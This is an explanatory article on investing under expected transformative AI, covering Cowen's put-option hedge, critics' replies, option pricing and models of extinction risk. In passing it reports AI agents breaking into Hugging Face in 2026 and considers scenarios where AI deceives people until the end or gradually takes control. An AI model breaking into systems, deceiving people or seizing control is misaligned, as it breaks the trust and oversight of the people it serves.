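# How to invest if you expect transformative AI: shorting the market, hedging and the limits of market foresight

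## What are people who fear advanced AI being asked to do with their money?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people expect it within about ten years, and many of them also think it may cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. If they are right, ordinary advice about saving and investing may be badly wrong for them. Economists, journalists and AI researchers have argued since 2023 over what they should do instead. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and the most persistent critic in this argument, says people with these fears should own something that pays when the stock market falls. Few of them do, and Cowen takes this as a reason to doubt how firmly they believe their own warnings.

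Cowen made his most specific request in August 2026, in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He wrote that worried investors should keep most of their money in their existing investments and spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. Cowen wants puts that are far "out of the money", so they pay only after a very large fall. The plan requires no borrowing. If no crash comes, the investor loses the money spent on the puts and can think of it as "a mistaken insurance policy".

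Cowen's advice is milder than the slogan "short the market" suggests. He does not want anyone to stake their savings on a collapse, and in the same post he comes close to endorsing the rule that an investor should never hold a net short position in an asset.

### How the dispute developed

The argument began in January 2023 with bonds, and at that stage nobody was accusing anyone of insincerity. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* that people who expect to be either very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI. Because rates were low, they concluded that either such AI is decades away or investors have made an enormous mistake that others can profit from. Cowen reprinted their summary in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* on Marginal Revolution the same month.

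On March 27, 2023, Cowen published his own essay on the danger, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). The reprint compares AI to the printing press, whose consequences nobody foresaw, and recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. It contains no argument about markets. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that "we cannot predict anything" does not lead to "it will be fine". Cowen had said that he saw no point in arguing with the pessimists on their chosen terms. His later appeal to markets fits that refusal, since a market price is evidence that does not depend on who wins the argument.

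The challenge took shape in October 2024 in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory*. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Cowen listed ten bad answers he had heard when he asked them whether they had thought about being short, and said that market prices did not support predictions of doom. In an addendum, he asked only that they regularly spend a small share of their wealth on puts.

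The argument resumed in August 2026, weeks after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The British journalist Tom Chivers complained that Cowen was missing the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen replied with *Mistakes in financial economics* and, the same month, Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), which responded to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, among others. Cowen answered the complaint that nobody knows which shares to short by saying that, in that case, the danger is not very systemic. He also thinks that uncertain timing is no excuse for not shorting, and that an investor does not need options that last ten years.

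In early September, Cowen posted market figures on Marginal Revolution that an OpenAI model had compiled for him. According to these figures, the big cybersecurity companies lost 65 to 80 billion dollars, or 8 to 10 percent of their value, after the Hugging Face disclosure, and had since regained about 58 billion. A fund of American insurance shares had risen 12 percent since the start of May, against 7.3 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Cowen admits that these are rough indicators and invites critics to name better ones. They bear more directly on the cost of hacking than on the chance of extinction, which would leave no insurers to pay claims.

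Matthew Yglesias replied on September 10 in his newsletter Slow Boring with *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias 2026), which did the most to clarify what the two sides disagree about.

### Powerful, and perhaps catastrophic

Yglesias says people who fear advanced AI believe both that its capabilities will accelerate in a way that transforms the world and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. The fear of extinction drives the policy proposals, but he thinks the expectation of rapid progress matters more for an investor. The most enthusiastic optimists share that expectation. The opposite financial view is that AI is a bubble.

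Cowen himself holds the first belief, or something near it. Asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance, he answered "Not much." He rejects the second, saying in an interview with the magazine The Point, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

Some people inside the AI industry hold both beliefs. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. Anthropic also warned that AI able to improve itself might be closer than many think. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was blunter, writing after the Hugging Face break-in that "This might be the last warning we get." Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of transformative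 AI Chow and colleagues had used in their essay, said the incident felt "more than 50 percent of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cowen quoted both on Marginal Revolution as examples of overreaction.

The split explains why the two camps talk past each other about track records. Yglesias reports that people worried about AI mostly gave him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in stock. That advice would have paid well. But as Rohit Krishnan notes in Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*, someone who buys Nvidia is betting that AI will be big and influential, not that it will be "deadly". Cowen adds that a long position earns a normal return even if its owner's reasons were wrong. Yglesias partly concedes the point, calling it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view is so hard to tell from optimism.

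Still, Cowen's plan doesn't involve selling the Nvidia shares. The remaining dispute is whether there will be a period when the danger is obvious enough to sink prices and people are still alive and able to collect. Cowen thinks that most bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe". One critic on Twitter replied that in his model, AIs control all infrastructure before any human starts to worry. Cowen answered that the critic was already worried himself, and that it is odd to expect the accumulating evidence to persuade oneself but hardly anyone else.

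That is a good answer to anyone who expects more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It is weaker against someone whose fear rests on a theoretical argument that others have already heard and rejected, because they need not expect any more evidence before a catastrophe. Krishnan started out close to Cowen's position but now accepts that people who can't say what will happen or when have very little to bet on.

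### The financial terms

An investor who is "long" owns an asset and gains when its price rises. A short seller gains when the price falls. The short seller borrows a share, sells it for 100 dollars, and must later buy a share to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to 40 dollars by then, the short seller keeps 60. If it has risen to 300, the short seller loses 200, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

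The buyer of a put option can lose only its price, called the premium. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and an investor pays 1 dollar for the right to sell it at 70 (the strike) during the coming year. The right is useless while the index stays above 70. If the index falls to 40, the option brings in 30 dollars, or 29 after the premium. A call option is a right to buy, so it pays when the price rises. A call with a strike of 130 and the same premium brings in 170 dollars if the index reaches 300. The table shows gains and losses after one year, using invented round numbers for the premiums.

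| Position (index at 100 today) | Index falls to 40 | Index stays at 100 | Index rises to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the index | −60 | 0 | +200 |
| Short sale of the index | +60 | 0 | −200 |
| Put, strike 70 | +29 | −1 | −1 |
| Call, strike 130 | −1 | −1 | +169 |
| Own the index and a put | −31 | −1 | +199 |
| Own the index and a call | −61 | −1 | +369 |

The row for the index and a put is a small version of Cowen's plan. The last row is close to other advice Yglesias has heard from people worried about AI, which is to buy out-of-the-money calls on index funds. Chivers is right that a short sale would be ruinous in the boom he expects, but that objection doesn't apply to a put, which costs its owner almost nothing in any one year, though the premiums add up if the wait is long. His other objection, that the payoff is useless to the dead, still applies.

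Even if the put loses money on average, and so is a poor bet, it can be worth buying as a hedge, because it pays out when its owner is otherwise worse off. House insurance works the same way. Say the index has a 2 percent chance of falling to 40 within the year and otherwise stays above 70. The put then returns 60 cents on average for each dollar of premium. But the owner might also lose their job in the crash, and an extra dollar would then do them more good than it does today. Economists call the good that one more dollar does its owner marginal utility, and the put is worth buying once marginal utility in the crash is about 1.7 times its normal level. For someone who thinks the chance of the crash is 5 percent, the put returns 1.50 dollars on average and is a good bet as well. This is roughly why Cowen says that the worriers' own views commit them to buying.

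Hedging of this kind is common. During a fall in technology shares in the autumn of 2026, investors bought puts to protect their gains on AI stocks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. They worried that AI shares were overpriced, and puts are clearly useful if they were right. But if everyone dies without warning, the marginal utility of money is zero and the put is worthless. Cowen remarks that losing the premium wouldn't matter then either, provided it came out of savings. That is true, but the case for buying puts then rests entirely on the slower scenarios.

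A bond that pays 100 dollars in ten years and sells for 74.41 dollars today has a yield, or annual return, of 3 percent. If buyers start demanding 5 percent, the price has to drop to 61.39 dollars, because the payment is fixed and only a lower price can raise the return. Anyone who expects yields to rise can therefore gain by betting against bonds. The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, so 5 percent interest with 3 percent inflation is a real rate of about 2 percent. Chow and colleagues measure it using government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The real rate on 30-year American bonds of this type was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

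To draw a conclusion about AI from such a number, the three economists need the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. If everyone could read that a 100-dollar share would be worth 120 next week, buyers would bid it up to almost 120 today. But they would do so only if they could profit from correcting the price. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the economists, argues that nobody would profit in this case, because a bet on the early arrival of AI ties up an investor's money until they are either dead or too rich for the gains to matter to them.

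Cowen says his advice depends only on prices falling at some point, once enough people see the danger, and not on a strong version of the efficient market hypothesis. If markets are bad at pricing remote risks, as some of his critics say, he considers that another reason to buy puts. This follows only if the error leaves puts underpriced, which someone who thinks investors are ignoring a catastrophe should expect.

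### Three questions in one dispute

The exchanges mix up three questions:

- What should someone who holds these beliefs own?
- What can anyone learn about the future of AI from market prices?
- What can an outsider learn about a person's beliefs from that person's portfolio?

Puts might be a poor purchase for a particular believer, because of their cost or because the believer expects no warning, even if bond prices are excellent evidence that transformative AI is far off. Cowen drew this distinction on Marginal Revolution in 2024, when he called the lack of support from market prices embarrassing for the pessimists "whether you should end up shorting the market or not".

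Cowen was less careful in August 2026. *Mistakes in financial economics* moves from giving advice to suggesting that the worriers do not buy puts perhaps because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". This follows only if puts are the right purchase given what the worriers believe, and the worriers know it. Two years earlier, Cowen had complained that he had never met an effective altruist who understood finance as well as they understand other subjects. If so, their failure to own puts may show only that they have not studied options. He replies that ignorance is no longer an excuse, since an AI system can now explain how to buy them.

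## What would investments be worth in each AI future?

Whether puts suit someone who fears AI depends on which disaster they expect, because share prices could soar in one and collapse in another. The table shows which way each investment would most likely move in each of six futures. The bonds are ordinary government bonds, and the puts are far out of the money, as in Cowen's plan.

| Future | Share index | AI shares | Government bonds | Puts on the index | Is money still useful to its owner? |
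|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom ended by sudden extinction | Rises, then worthless | Rise most, then worthless | Lose value as interest rates rise, then worthless | Expire worthless | Only until the end |
| Markets rise while most people lose income or control | Probably rises | Rise more | Lose value as interest rates rise | Expire worthless | Very, for people who have lost their wages |
| Visible catastrophe with a market crash | Falls steeply | Fall steeply | Probably gain, unless the state itself is in trouble | Pay, if markets still function | Yes, for as long as people survive |
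| Broad prosperity | Rises | Probably rise | Lose value as interest rates rise | Expire worthless | Less than today, because most people are rich |
| Political halt to AI | Falls at first | Fall steeply | Probably gain | Pay if the fall is deep enough | Yes |
| AI disappoints | Falls | Fall most | Probably gain | Pay if the fall is deep enough | Yes |

Some of these entries could easily be wrong, and the least certain is the one for the share index in the future where most people lose out. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this case. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper to a specification. In its model, a sudden jump in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the fraction that goes to ordinary households, so they consume 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy, so anyone who owns their shares recovers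 some of the loss.

Shareholders might not do so well. In *AI and the stock market*, the portfolio manager Lamont says the worst case for them is that today's stock market resembles Blockbuster in 1999, the video rental chain that Netflix later helped put out of business, and the profits from AI go to companies that aren't listed yet. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Krugman discusses a memo by Citrini Research, written as if in 2028, looking back on a crisis of 2026 and 2027 in which AI displaces people. Some reports blamed the memo for part of a market fall the following Monday, though Krugman didn't know whether they were right. If they were, investors don't take it for granted that displacement would be good for shares.

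A political halt to AI might hurt the index more than the economy. Yglesias thinks the workers and materials now used to build data centers would go to other uses, so it is a mistake to estimate growth under a slowdown by subtracting data-center construction from recent growth. But shareholders who have paid for AI profits that never arrive would still lose money.

Bonds may not cushion a fall in AI shares either. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 8 percent between October 6 and the start of November, according to Kotlikoff (2026). In *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, he warned that a crash led by AI might not reverse within his readers' lifetimes. The Jerusalem Post reported that borrowing costs rose as AI shares fell, and higher borrowing costs tend to lower the price of existing bonds. Investors also bought credit-default swaps, which pay out when a borrower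 defaults.

Put options pay off in the visible catastrophe. They may also pay off after a halt or a disappointment, when nobody's life is in danger. In the other three futures, the buyer loses the premium.

### Why the chance of sudden extinction drops out

Sudden extinction makes every investment worthless, so under fairly standard assumptions, a person who thinks it likely should hold the same investments as a person who thinks it impossible.

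Call the chance of extinction x. Economists usually assume that an investor picks the portfolio with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how well off the investor would be in each outcome, weighted by probability. Let D be the utility of extinction and u(W) the utility of being alive with wealth W. The investor then maximizes

x × D + (1 − x) × E[u(W), given survival]

where E stands for the average. D may be as terrible as anyone likes, but it is equally terrible for every portfolio, so the first term has no bearing on the choice. The factor (1 − x) shrinks every portfolio's score in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. A portfolio that beats another at x = 0 also beats it at x = 0.5 or x = 0.99.

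For a worked example, take an investor who divides their savings between shares and cash. If humanity survives, shares have a 60 percent chance of doubling and a 40 percent chance of halving, while cash keeps its value. Utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common choice under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. An investor with a fraction f in shares ends up with 1 + f for each dollar after a boom and 1 − 0.5f after a slump, so the score given survival is

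0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − 0.5f)

The best f is where putting slightly more in shares would gain as much in the boom as it would lose in the slump. That happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.2/(1 − 0.5f), which gives f = 0.8. At x = 0.5 both sides halve, so the solution is still 0.8. The table sets D to zero for simplicity.

| Position in shares | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short sale worth 20% of savings | −0.096 | −0.048 |
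| None | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of savings | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| 80% of savings | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| 100% of savings | 0.139 | 0.069 |

The chance of extinction does change how much to save. If this investor's life has two equal periods and extinction may come between them with probability x, the best fraction to save is (1 − x)/(2 − x), which is a half at x = 0 and a third at x = 0.5. In both cases 80 percent of the savings goes into shares.

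Robert Merton reached this result around 1970, long before the argument about AI, by studying investors who die at a random moment. He found that the best fraction to hold in shares does not depend on the date of death, and *Non-concave expected utility optimization with uncertain time horizon* (Dehm, Nguyen and Stadje, 2020) confirms this. The fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where μ is the expected return on shares, r the return on a safe bond, σ the volatility of shares and γ the investor's dislike of risk (γ = 1 corresponds to log utility). If shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than bonds and have a volatility of 25 percent, a log investor holds 80 percent in shares.

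Dehm and colleagues also find an exception. The timing of the end does affect the best strategy for a manager whose bonus starts only above some threshold. Such a manager gains from good results without sharing fully in bad ones. Employees of AI companies who hold stock options may be in a similar position.

In November 2024, the blog Model Thinking applied this reasoning to Cowen's challenge in a post called *The end times portfolio is long*, which *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints in part. The post models an investor choosing among a bond, an AI share and a non-AI share, and concludes that a high estimated probability of doom does not reduce the best holding of shares. It also argues for owning both kinds of share, since a mix is less risky as long as their returns aren't perfectly correlated. The post assumes that average returns and risks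 stay the same from year to year, which is strange if the investor expects AI to transform the economy. Investors with log utility don't need this assumption because they only have to look one period ahead.

### Where the result fails

The derivation assumes that extinction comes without usable warning, that the investor's money can't reduce the risk of it, that no person or cause the investor cares about outlives them, and that the chance of extinction is unrelated to market returns.

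The assumption about market returns is the hardest to believe, because people who fear AI mostly expect the danger to come from the same powerful systems that would produce the boom. *Log-optimal and numéraire portfolios for market models stopped at a random time* (Choulli and Yansori, 2018) proves that a random investment horizon affects a log investor's choice of portfolio only through its correlation with asset prices. *Optimal investment decisions when time-horizon is uncertain* (Blanchet-Scalliet, El Karoui and colleagues, 2008) likewise finds that the choice changes once the horizon is linked to returns.

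The change can be large. Suppose that half of all booms end in immediate extinction, while slumps are safe. The investor in the example now has a 30 percent chance of living through a boom and still has a 40 percent chance of a slump, so the best holding of shares drops from 80 percent to 29 percent. If more than two thirds of booms are fatal, the investor should sell shares short, because AI has disappointed in most of the futures where they are alive to spend money. The short position makes money because AI disappoints and doesn't depend on dangerous AI causing a crash.

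Extinction risk also lowers market prices in Chen's model. Extinction happens there only as part of a sudden jump in AI, so it removes some of the outcomes in which AI shares pay the most. With a 1 percent chance of such a jump each year, AI shares are worth 26.5 times their annual dividends if extinction is impossible and 20.5 times if one jump in five causes extinction. Other shares fall only from 13.3 to 12.0 times their dividends.

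If everybody dies, having heirs doesn't change what a hedge is worth. But an engineered pandemic or a war could kill the investor and leave relatives or a favorite charity in a damaged economy, where a hedge would help them. Such a catastrophe belongs with the crashes that people survive.

Money can also reduce the danger itself. If a donor lowers x by funding AI safety research, x no longer drops out. Such a donor wants to be rich in the futures where an extra dollar does most to prevent disaster. If research money matters most when AI is advancing very quickly, AI shares may be better than puts. If the best opportunity comes during a brief public scare, when lawmakers are willing to act and share prices are low, puts look better.

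### What a few months of warning change

Now suppose that some catastrophes become visible before they kill anyone, and that markets crash at that point. An investor with log utility and no impatience should weight each future by its probability multiplied by the years they can still expect to live in it. Sudden extinction gets no weight, a catastrophe with six months of warning gets a little, and one that people have a fair chance of stopping gets a lot more.

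Suppose an investor who would otherwise expect to live another 20 years sees a 50 percent chance of no catastrophe, a 40 percent chance of sudden extinction and a 10 percent chance of a visible catastrophe in which shares lose 80 percent of their value. Without a catastrophe, shares double or halve with the same odds as before. If everyone is certain to die six months after the crash, the best allocation to shares is 78 percent, barely below the 80 percent that is best when extinction is always sudden. If there is instead an even chance that humanity stops the catastrophe and the investor lives on, the best allocation is about 50 percent.

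A warning therefore restores a reason to hedge, but a few months' warning alone adds little to the hedge's value, because a person with years of savings and six months to live is hardly short of money, even after a crash. The hedge is worth much more in a scare that people survive, because they then have to live on their remaining savings for decades. Money would also be worth more than this calculation implies if it could buy safety during those months or help prevent the catastrophe.

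Holding fewer shares is the simplest hedge against a crash, but it gives up part of the gains from a boom. If premiums are low enough, an investor can instead keep the shares and buy a put for protection.

### The boom, the tail and the futures in between

In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Chivers objects to shorting because the median forecast is a boom and in the worst case everyone dies. He is right that the worst case is no reason to short if it comes suddenly and is unrelated to the boom, because it then gets no weight in the decision, however likely it is.

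The median is a poor guide to the rest of the portfolio, though, because an investor could end up in any of the futures, including the crash that people survive, the political halt and the disappointment. In those three, a put pays and its owner can use the money.

Yglesias thinks that safety advocates and optimists are making the same market forecast. He admits that it matters mathematically whether the chance of extinction is 5 percent or 85 percent, but he thinks only financial professionals need to care about the difference.

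Even professionals can ignore extinction when choosing a portfolio if it would be sudden and unrelated to returns, but everyone should account for it if it would immediately follow the boom. In the earlier example with two outcomes for shares, the log investor holds 76 percent of their savings in shares when 5 percent of booms are fatal, but shorts shares worth 45 percent of their savings when 85 percent are. The gap is much smaller if a fatal boom first lasts for ten of the investor's remaining 20 years, because they have a decade to enjoy the gains. The best position at 85 percent is then to hold 39 percent in shares. Yglesias is therefore about right for people who think extinction is fairly unlikely or expect a long boom first, but someone who thinks that powerful AI will almost certainly kill everyone soon after it arrives shouldn't have the same portfolio as an optimist.

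Cowen replies that most bad futures pass through visible trouble first, which gives the owner of a put time to sell it. Krishnan makes the same point in Strange Loop Canon, asking why someone worried about AI should think that nobody else can be persuaded until everyone is dead. If evidence of danger keeps appearing, opinion should shift about as fast as AI advances. Krishnan therefore thinks it makes sense to keep buying long-dated puts as old ones expire, unless the catastrophe is almost instantaneous.

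But a put helps only if visible trouble pushes share prices down. AI systems might run companies very profitably and trade with one another while people gradually lose control of both the companies and the trade, and the index could rise throughout. Even an alarming incident may barely move it. In Cowen's September figures, the S&P 500 fund was up over a period that included the break-in at Hugging Face.

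The hedge Cowen recommends therefore makes sense for only one kind of catastrophe, a gradual one that also brings a market crash. An investor who gives that future a 10 percent chance and thinks people could survive it has good reason to check the price of put options, but one who expects AI to deceive everyone until the last day has no such reason, even if they think extinction is nearly certain.

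## Can short selling or put options insure against an AI catastrophe?

An investor who wants to profit from a crash can short the index or buy puts on it. The choice matters most if share prices soar before they collapse, as many people who fear AI expect.

### Selling the index short

Suppose an investor borrows units of an index fund worth 100 dollars and sells them. The broker keeps the 100 dollars and requires another 50 from the investor as collateral, known as margin. The broker also requires the total, initially 150 dollars, to stay above 130 percent of the cost of buying the units back. (These terms are hypothetical.) Once the index rises by about 15 percent, the 150 dollars is too little, and the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more money. If the investor can't pay, the broker buys the units back at the higher price and the loss is final.

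If the index doubles, the broker requires 260 dollars in the account, so the investor must have added another 110 dollars to keep open a position that began with 50. The position is also riskier, because each further 1 percent rise costs 2 dollars instead of 1.

Even an investor who meets every margin call may find that the crash comes too late:

| What the index does | Where it ends | Short seller's gain, before costs |
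|---|---|---|
| Falls 60% at once | 40 | +60 |
| Doubles, then falls 60% | 80 | +20 |
| Triples, then falls 60% | 120 | −20 |

The investor in the last row predicted a 60 percent crash, was right, and still lost money.

Holding a short position while waiting for a crash also costs money. A short seller owes the lender every dividend the fund pays, plus a borrowing fee. With dividends of 1 percent and a fee of 0.5 percent, a 100-dollar short position costs 1.50 dollars in the first year and more as the index rises. Interest on the collateral offsets some of this if the broker passes it on. But shares have usually returned more than cash, so a short seller should expect to lose money in an ordinary year. At 7 percent a year, an index doubles in about ten years, even without a boost from AI.

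An investor can limit the risk of a short sale by keeping it small. Someone who shorts 5 percent of their savings loses 10 percent of them if the index triples. But the same position gains just 3 percent of savings if the index falls 60 percent, which is too little to be much insurance. Krishnan makes the general point in Strange Loop Canon that markets are path dependent, so a short seller can go broke before other investors come round to the same view.

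### What a distant put costs

Cowen's plan avoids margin calls, because the buyer of a put pays once and owes nothing more. He doesn't name a strike or an expiry date, so this example uses a one-year put with a strike of 60 on an index at 100. When the put expires, the buyer gets a new one with a strike at 60 percent of the index's level at that time.

The Black–Scholes formula gives a rough price. The idea behind it is that a trader could reproduce the put's payoff by constantly adjusting a position in the index and in cash, so the put should cost what that trading costs. For a put, the formula is

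P = K e^(−rT) N(−d₂) − S e^(−qT) N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r − q + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the index today, K the strike, T the time to expiry in years, r the interest rate, q the dividend yield and σ the volatility, which measures the size of price swings over a year. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve comes out below x. With S = 100, K = 60, T = 1, r = 4 percent, q = 1 percent and σ = 30 percent, d₁ is about 1.95 and d₂ about 1.65. The premium is then

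57.65 × 0.0492 − 99.00 × 0.0254 ≈ 0.32

If the index ends the year at 40, the put pays 20, about 63 times the premium. Assuming it pays nothing otherwise, the put breaks even on average if the chance of that outcome is about 1.6 percent a year.

If the index ends at 65, however, the put expires worthless, even though its owner has lost 35 percent on their shares. A crash of about that size happened in 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 34 percent between February 19 and March 23, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020).

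The owner of the put can do better by selling early. Suppose the index drops to 65 halfway through the year and frightened investors price options as if volatility were 50 percent. The put is then worth about 6 by the same formula, or 19 times what it cost, even though it would pay nothing if it expired that day. Cowen relies on this when he writes about cashing in at intermediate points. But the owner has to sell during the panic, because the value disappears if prices recover.

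Volatility is the only input nobody can look up, because it concerns the future. Traders therefore use the formula to work out what volatility would justify an option's market price, and they call the result the implied volatility. The best-known measure is the VIX, which the exchange company Cboe calculates for the next 30 days from the prices of S&P 500 options. It averaged about 18 over the year to mid-November 2026, with a low of 13.47 and a high of 31.05 (Tiarsmith 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*). The example uses 30 percent because puts with strikes far below the market usually have a higher implied volatility. Black–Scholes assumes that prices move smoothly, but sellers of these puts know that prices sometimes jump.

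The premium is very sensitive to this assumption:

| Implied volatility | Premium for the 60 strike | Yearly chance of 40 at which the put breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 1.6% |
| 40% | 1.21 | 6.1% |

Calling puts cheap or too expensive is mostly a claim about implied volatility at a strike far below the current price. The VIX is only a loose guide to that volatility, because it covers one month and draws on many strikes.

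The S&P 500 stood at about 7,371 on December 1, 2026, according to *Cboe Volatility Index (VIX) Drops 34% in a Week* (Duprey, 2026). A standard option on the index covers 100 times its level, or about 737,000 dollars. At the example's price of 0.32 percent of that amount, one put with a strike near 4,420 would cost about 2,350 dollars, so Cowen's 5,000 dollars a year would buy two. If the index ended the year 60 percent lower, the two puts would pay about 295,000 dollars in total.

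That is far more insurance than most people need. Someone with 200,000 dollars in an index fund would lose 120,000 in such a crash and collect 295,000 from the puts. They could insure the whole fund at the 60 strike for about 640 dollars a year by using smaller contracts. Spending Cowen's 5,000 dollars a year would cost them 2.5 percent of the fund and amount to a bet on a crash. That sum fits a portfolio of about 1.5 million dollars.

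### What buyers of puts have earned

The longest record comes from the Cboe S&P 500 5% Put Protection Index, or PPUT. It tracks a strategy of holding the S&P 500 and buying a put each month with a strike 5 percent below the market. Cboe launched the index in 2015 and calculated earlier values from old prices. *A Hypothetical Look at 35 Years of Indexes that "Buy" SPX Options* (Moran, 2021) compares PPUT with the S&P 500 from mid-1986 to mid-2021. The S&P 500 had 35 months with losses of 6 percent or more, and PPUT had 18. But PPUT had fewer months with large gains, and its average annual return was lower.

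Cboe's *Portfolio Protection* shows how uneven protection was in six bad quarters. The last column is a Cboe index that combines shares with call options on the VIX, which pay out when the VIX jumps. Its figures begin with the 2008 crisis.

| Quarter | S&P 500 | Shares plus monthly puts | Shares plus VIX calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2001 | −14.7% | −4.1% | – |
| Third quarter 2002 | −17.3% | −9.1% | – |
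| Fourth quarter 2008 | −21.9% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Third quarter 2011 | −13.9% | −8.0% | −6.8% |
| First quarter 2020 | −19.6% | 0.0% | +54.9% |
| Second quarter 2022 | −16.1% | −13.1% | −18.2% |

The puts worked well in the sudden crash of 2020 but barely helped in 2022, when shares slid for months. AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow* (2022) found the same contrast among funds that specialize in crash protection, though AQR is an investment firm that sells competing strategies and has long criticized put buying. The contrast arises because monthly puts pay only if the index falls far enough within a single month. If an index falls 4 percent every month for a year, it loses 39 percent, but monthly puts with strikes 5 percent down never pay. Cowen's yearly put would also narrowly fail to pay.

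*Pathetic Protection* (Israelov, 2017), by a researcher at AQR, compared PPUT with the cheapest alternative, which is to own fewer shares. Using data from July 1986 to May 2016, it matched PPUT with a mix of shares and cash that earned the same return (CXO Advisory, *Do Protective Equity Index Puts Work Well?*), and the mix had smaller falls from peak to trough. In one of the paper's comparisons, reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, holding fewer shares gave the better result 97 percent of the time over very short periods and always over longer ones.

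Puts have had poor returns because their sellers charge for taking on the risk. Over the long run, the volatility implied by S&P 500 options was 4.2 percentage points higher than the volatility that followed, according to Cboe's *White Paper Shows Volatility Risk Premium Facilitated Higher Risk-Adjusted Returns*. A buyer can therefore correctly predict more turbulent markets and still lose money. Israelov and his colleague Nielsen explain, in a passage quoted in Advisorpedia's *The Cost of Tail Risk Protection*, that an option gains only if volatility rises above the level already in its price. Another AQR study, quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio* (2020), found that buyers of out-of-the-money puts lost money in every decade of a sample of about 35 years, even though it included the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020.

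Managers of "tail-risk" funds, which buy protection against rare and extreme losses, reply that AQR tested the wrong thing. An index of such funds rose 57 percent in the first quarter of 2020, according to CAIA, an association of investment analysts. Universa, a fund that Nassim Taleb advises, reported a return of 3,612 percent and told investors that a portfolio of shares with a small stake in the fund had beaten the S&P 500 since March 2008. Taleb said AQR's approach was far inferior to Universa's, as AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return* reports. Advisor Perspectives, which looked at options much further out of the money than PPUT's, sided with Taleb.

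Universa's comparison begins shortly before one historic crash and ends during another, and almost any insurance looks good over such a period. For the same reason, PPUT itself had the best return of six indices from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2021, according to Cboe's *Benchmark Indices Series*. Still, Taleb has a point about the options. A monthly put 5 percent below the market insures against ordinary bad months, and its poor record is weak evidence about a yearly put 40 percent below. The 35-year sample is also short for judging a contract that might pay out once in 60 years, and past crashes can't show whether sellers charge enough for a danger that has never occurred.

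The practical advice in *Tail Risk Hedging* (AQR, 2020) applies better to AI. The paper favors trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, so they can profit from a long decline. But these funds need time to change their positions, so they would do little for someone who expects an AI catastrophe to crash markets in a week.

### Funds that bet on volatility

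Someone who expects AI to make the world stranger, but doesn't know whether prices will rise or fall, might prefer to bet on volatility itself, as Krishnan also suggests. The VIX is a calculation, so nobody can buy it. Volatility funds instead hold VIX futures, contracts that pay according to the VIX's level on a set date.

In calm periods, later futures usually cost more than the current level of the VIX, because a scare could come at any time before they expire. Suppose the VIX is at 16 and a future that expires in three months costs 19. If nothing happens, the future's price falls to 16 as it nears expiry, and the fund loses 16 percent. It then buys another future at 19. Cboe's *Index Insights* (2026) reports a similar gap in July 2026, when the VIX ended the month at 15.99 while Cboe's three-month measure stayed near 19.

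These losses compound, so a fund that lost 5 percent a month would lose 46 percent in a year and 95 percent in five years. Its price would then have to rise about 22-fold for its first investors to break even. In a panic, VIX futures also jump less than the VIX itself, because traders expect the panic to fade. Such a fund might suit someone who expects trouble next month, but it is close to useless for someone who expects it sometime in the next decade.

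Puts also lose value while nothing happens, but a cheap distant one puts only a small premium at risk each year.

### What share prices did after the incidents of 2026

The second half of 2026, when AI companies disclosed a series of security incidents, is a modest test of Cowen's claim that frightening events will push prices down in time.

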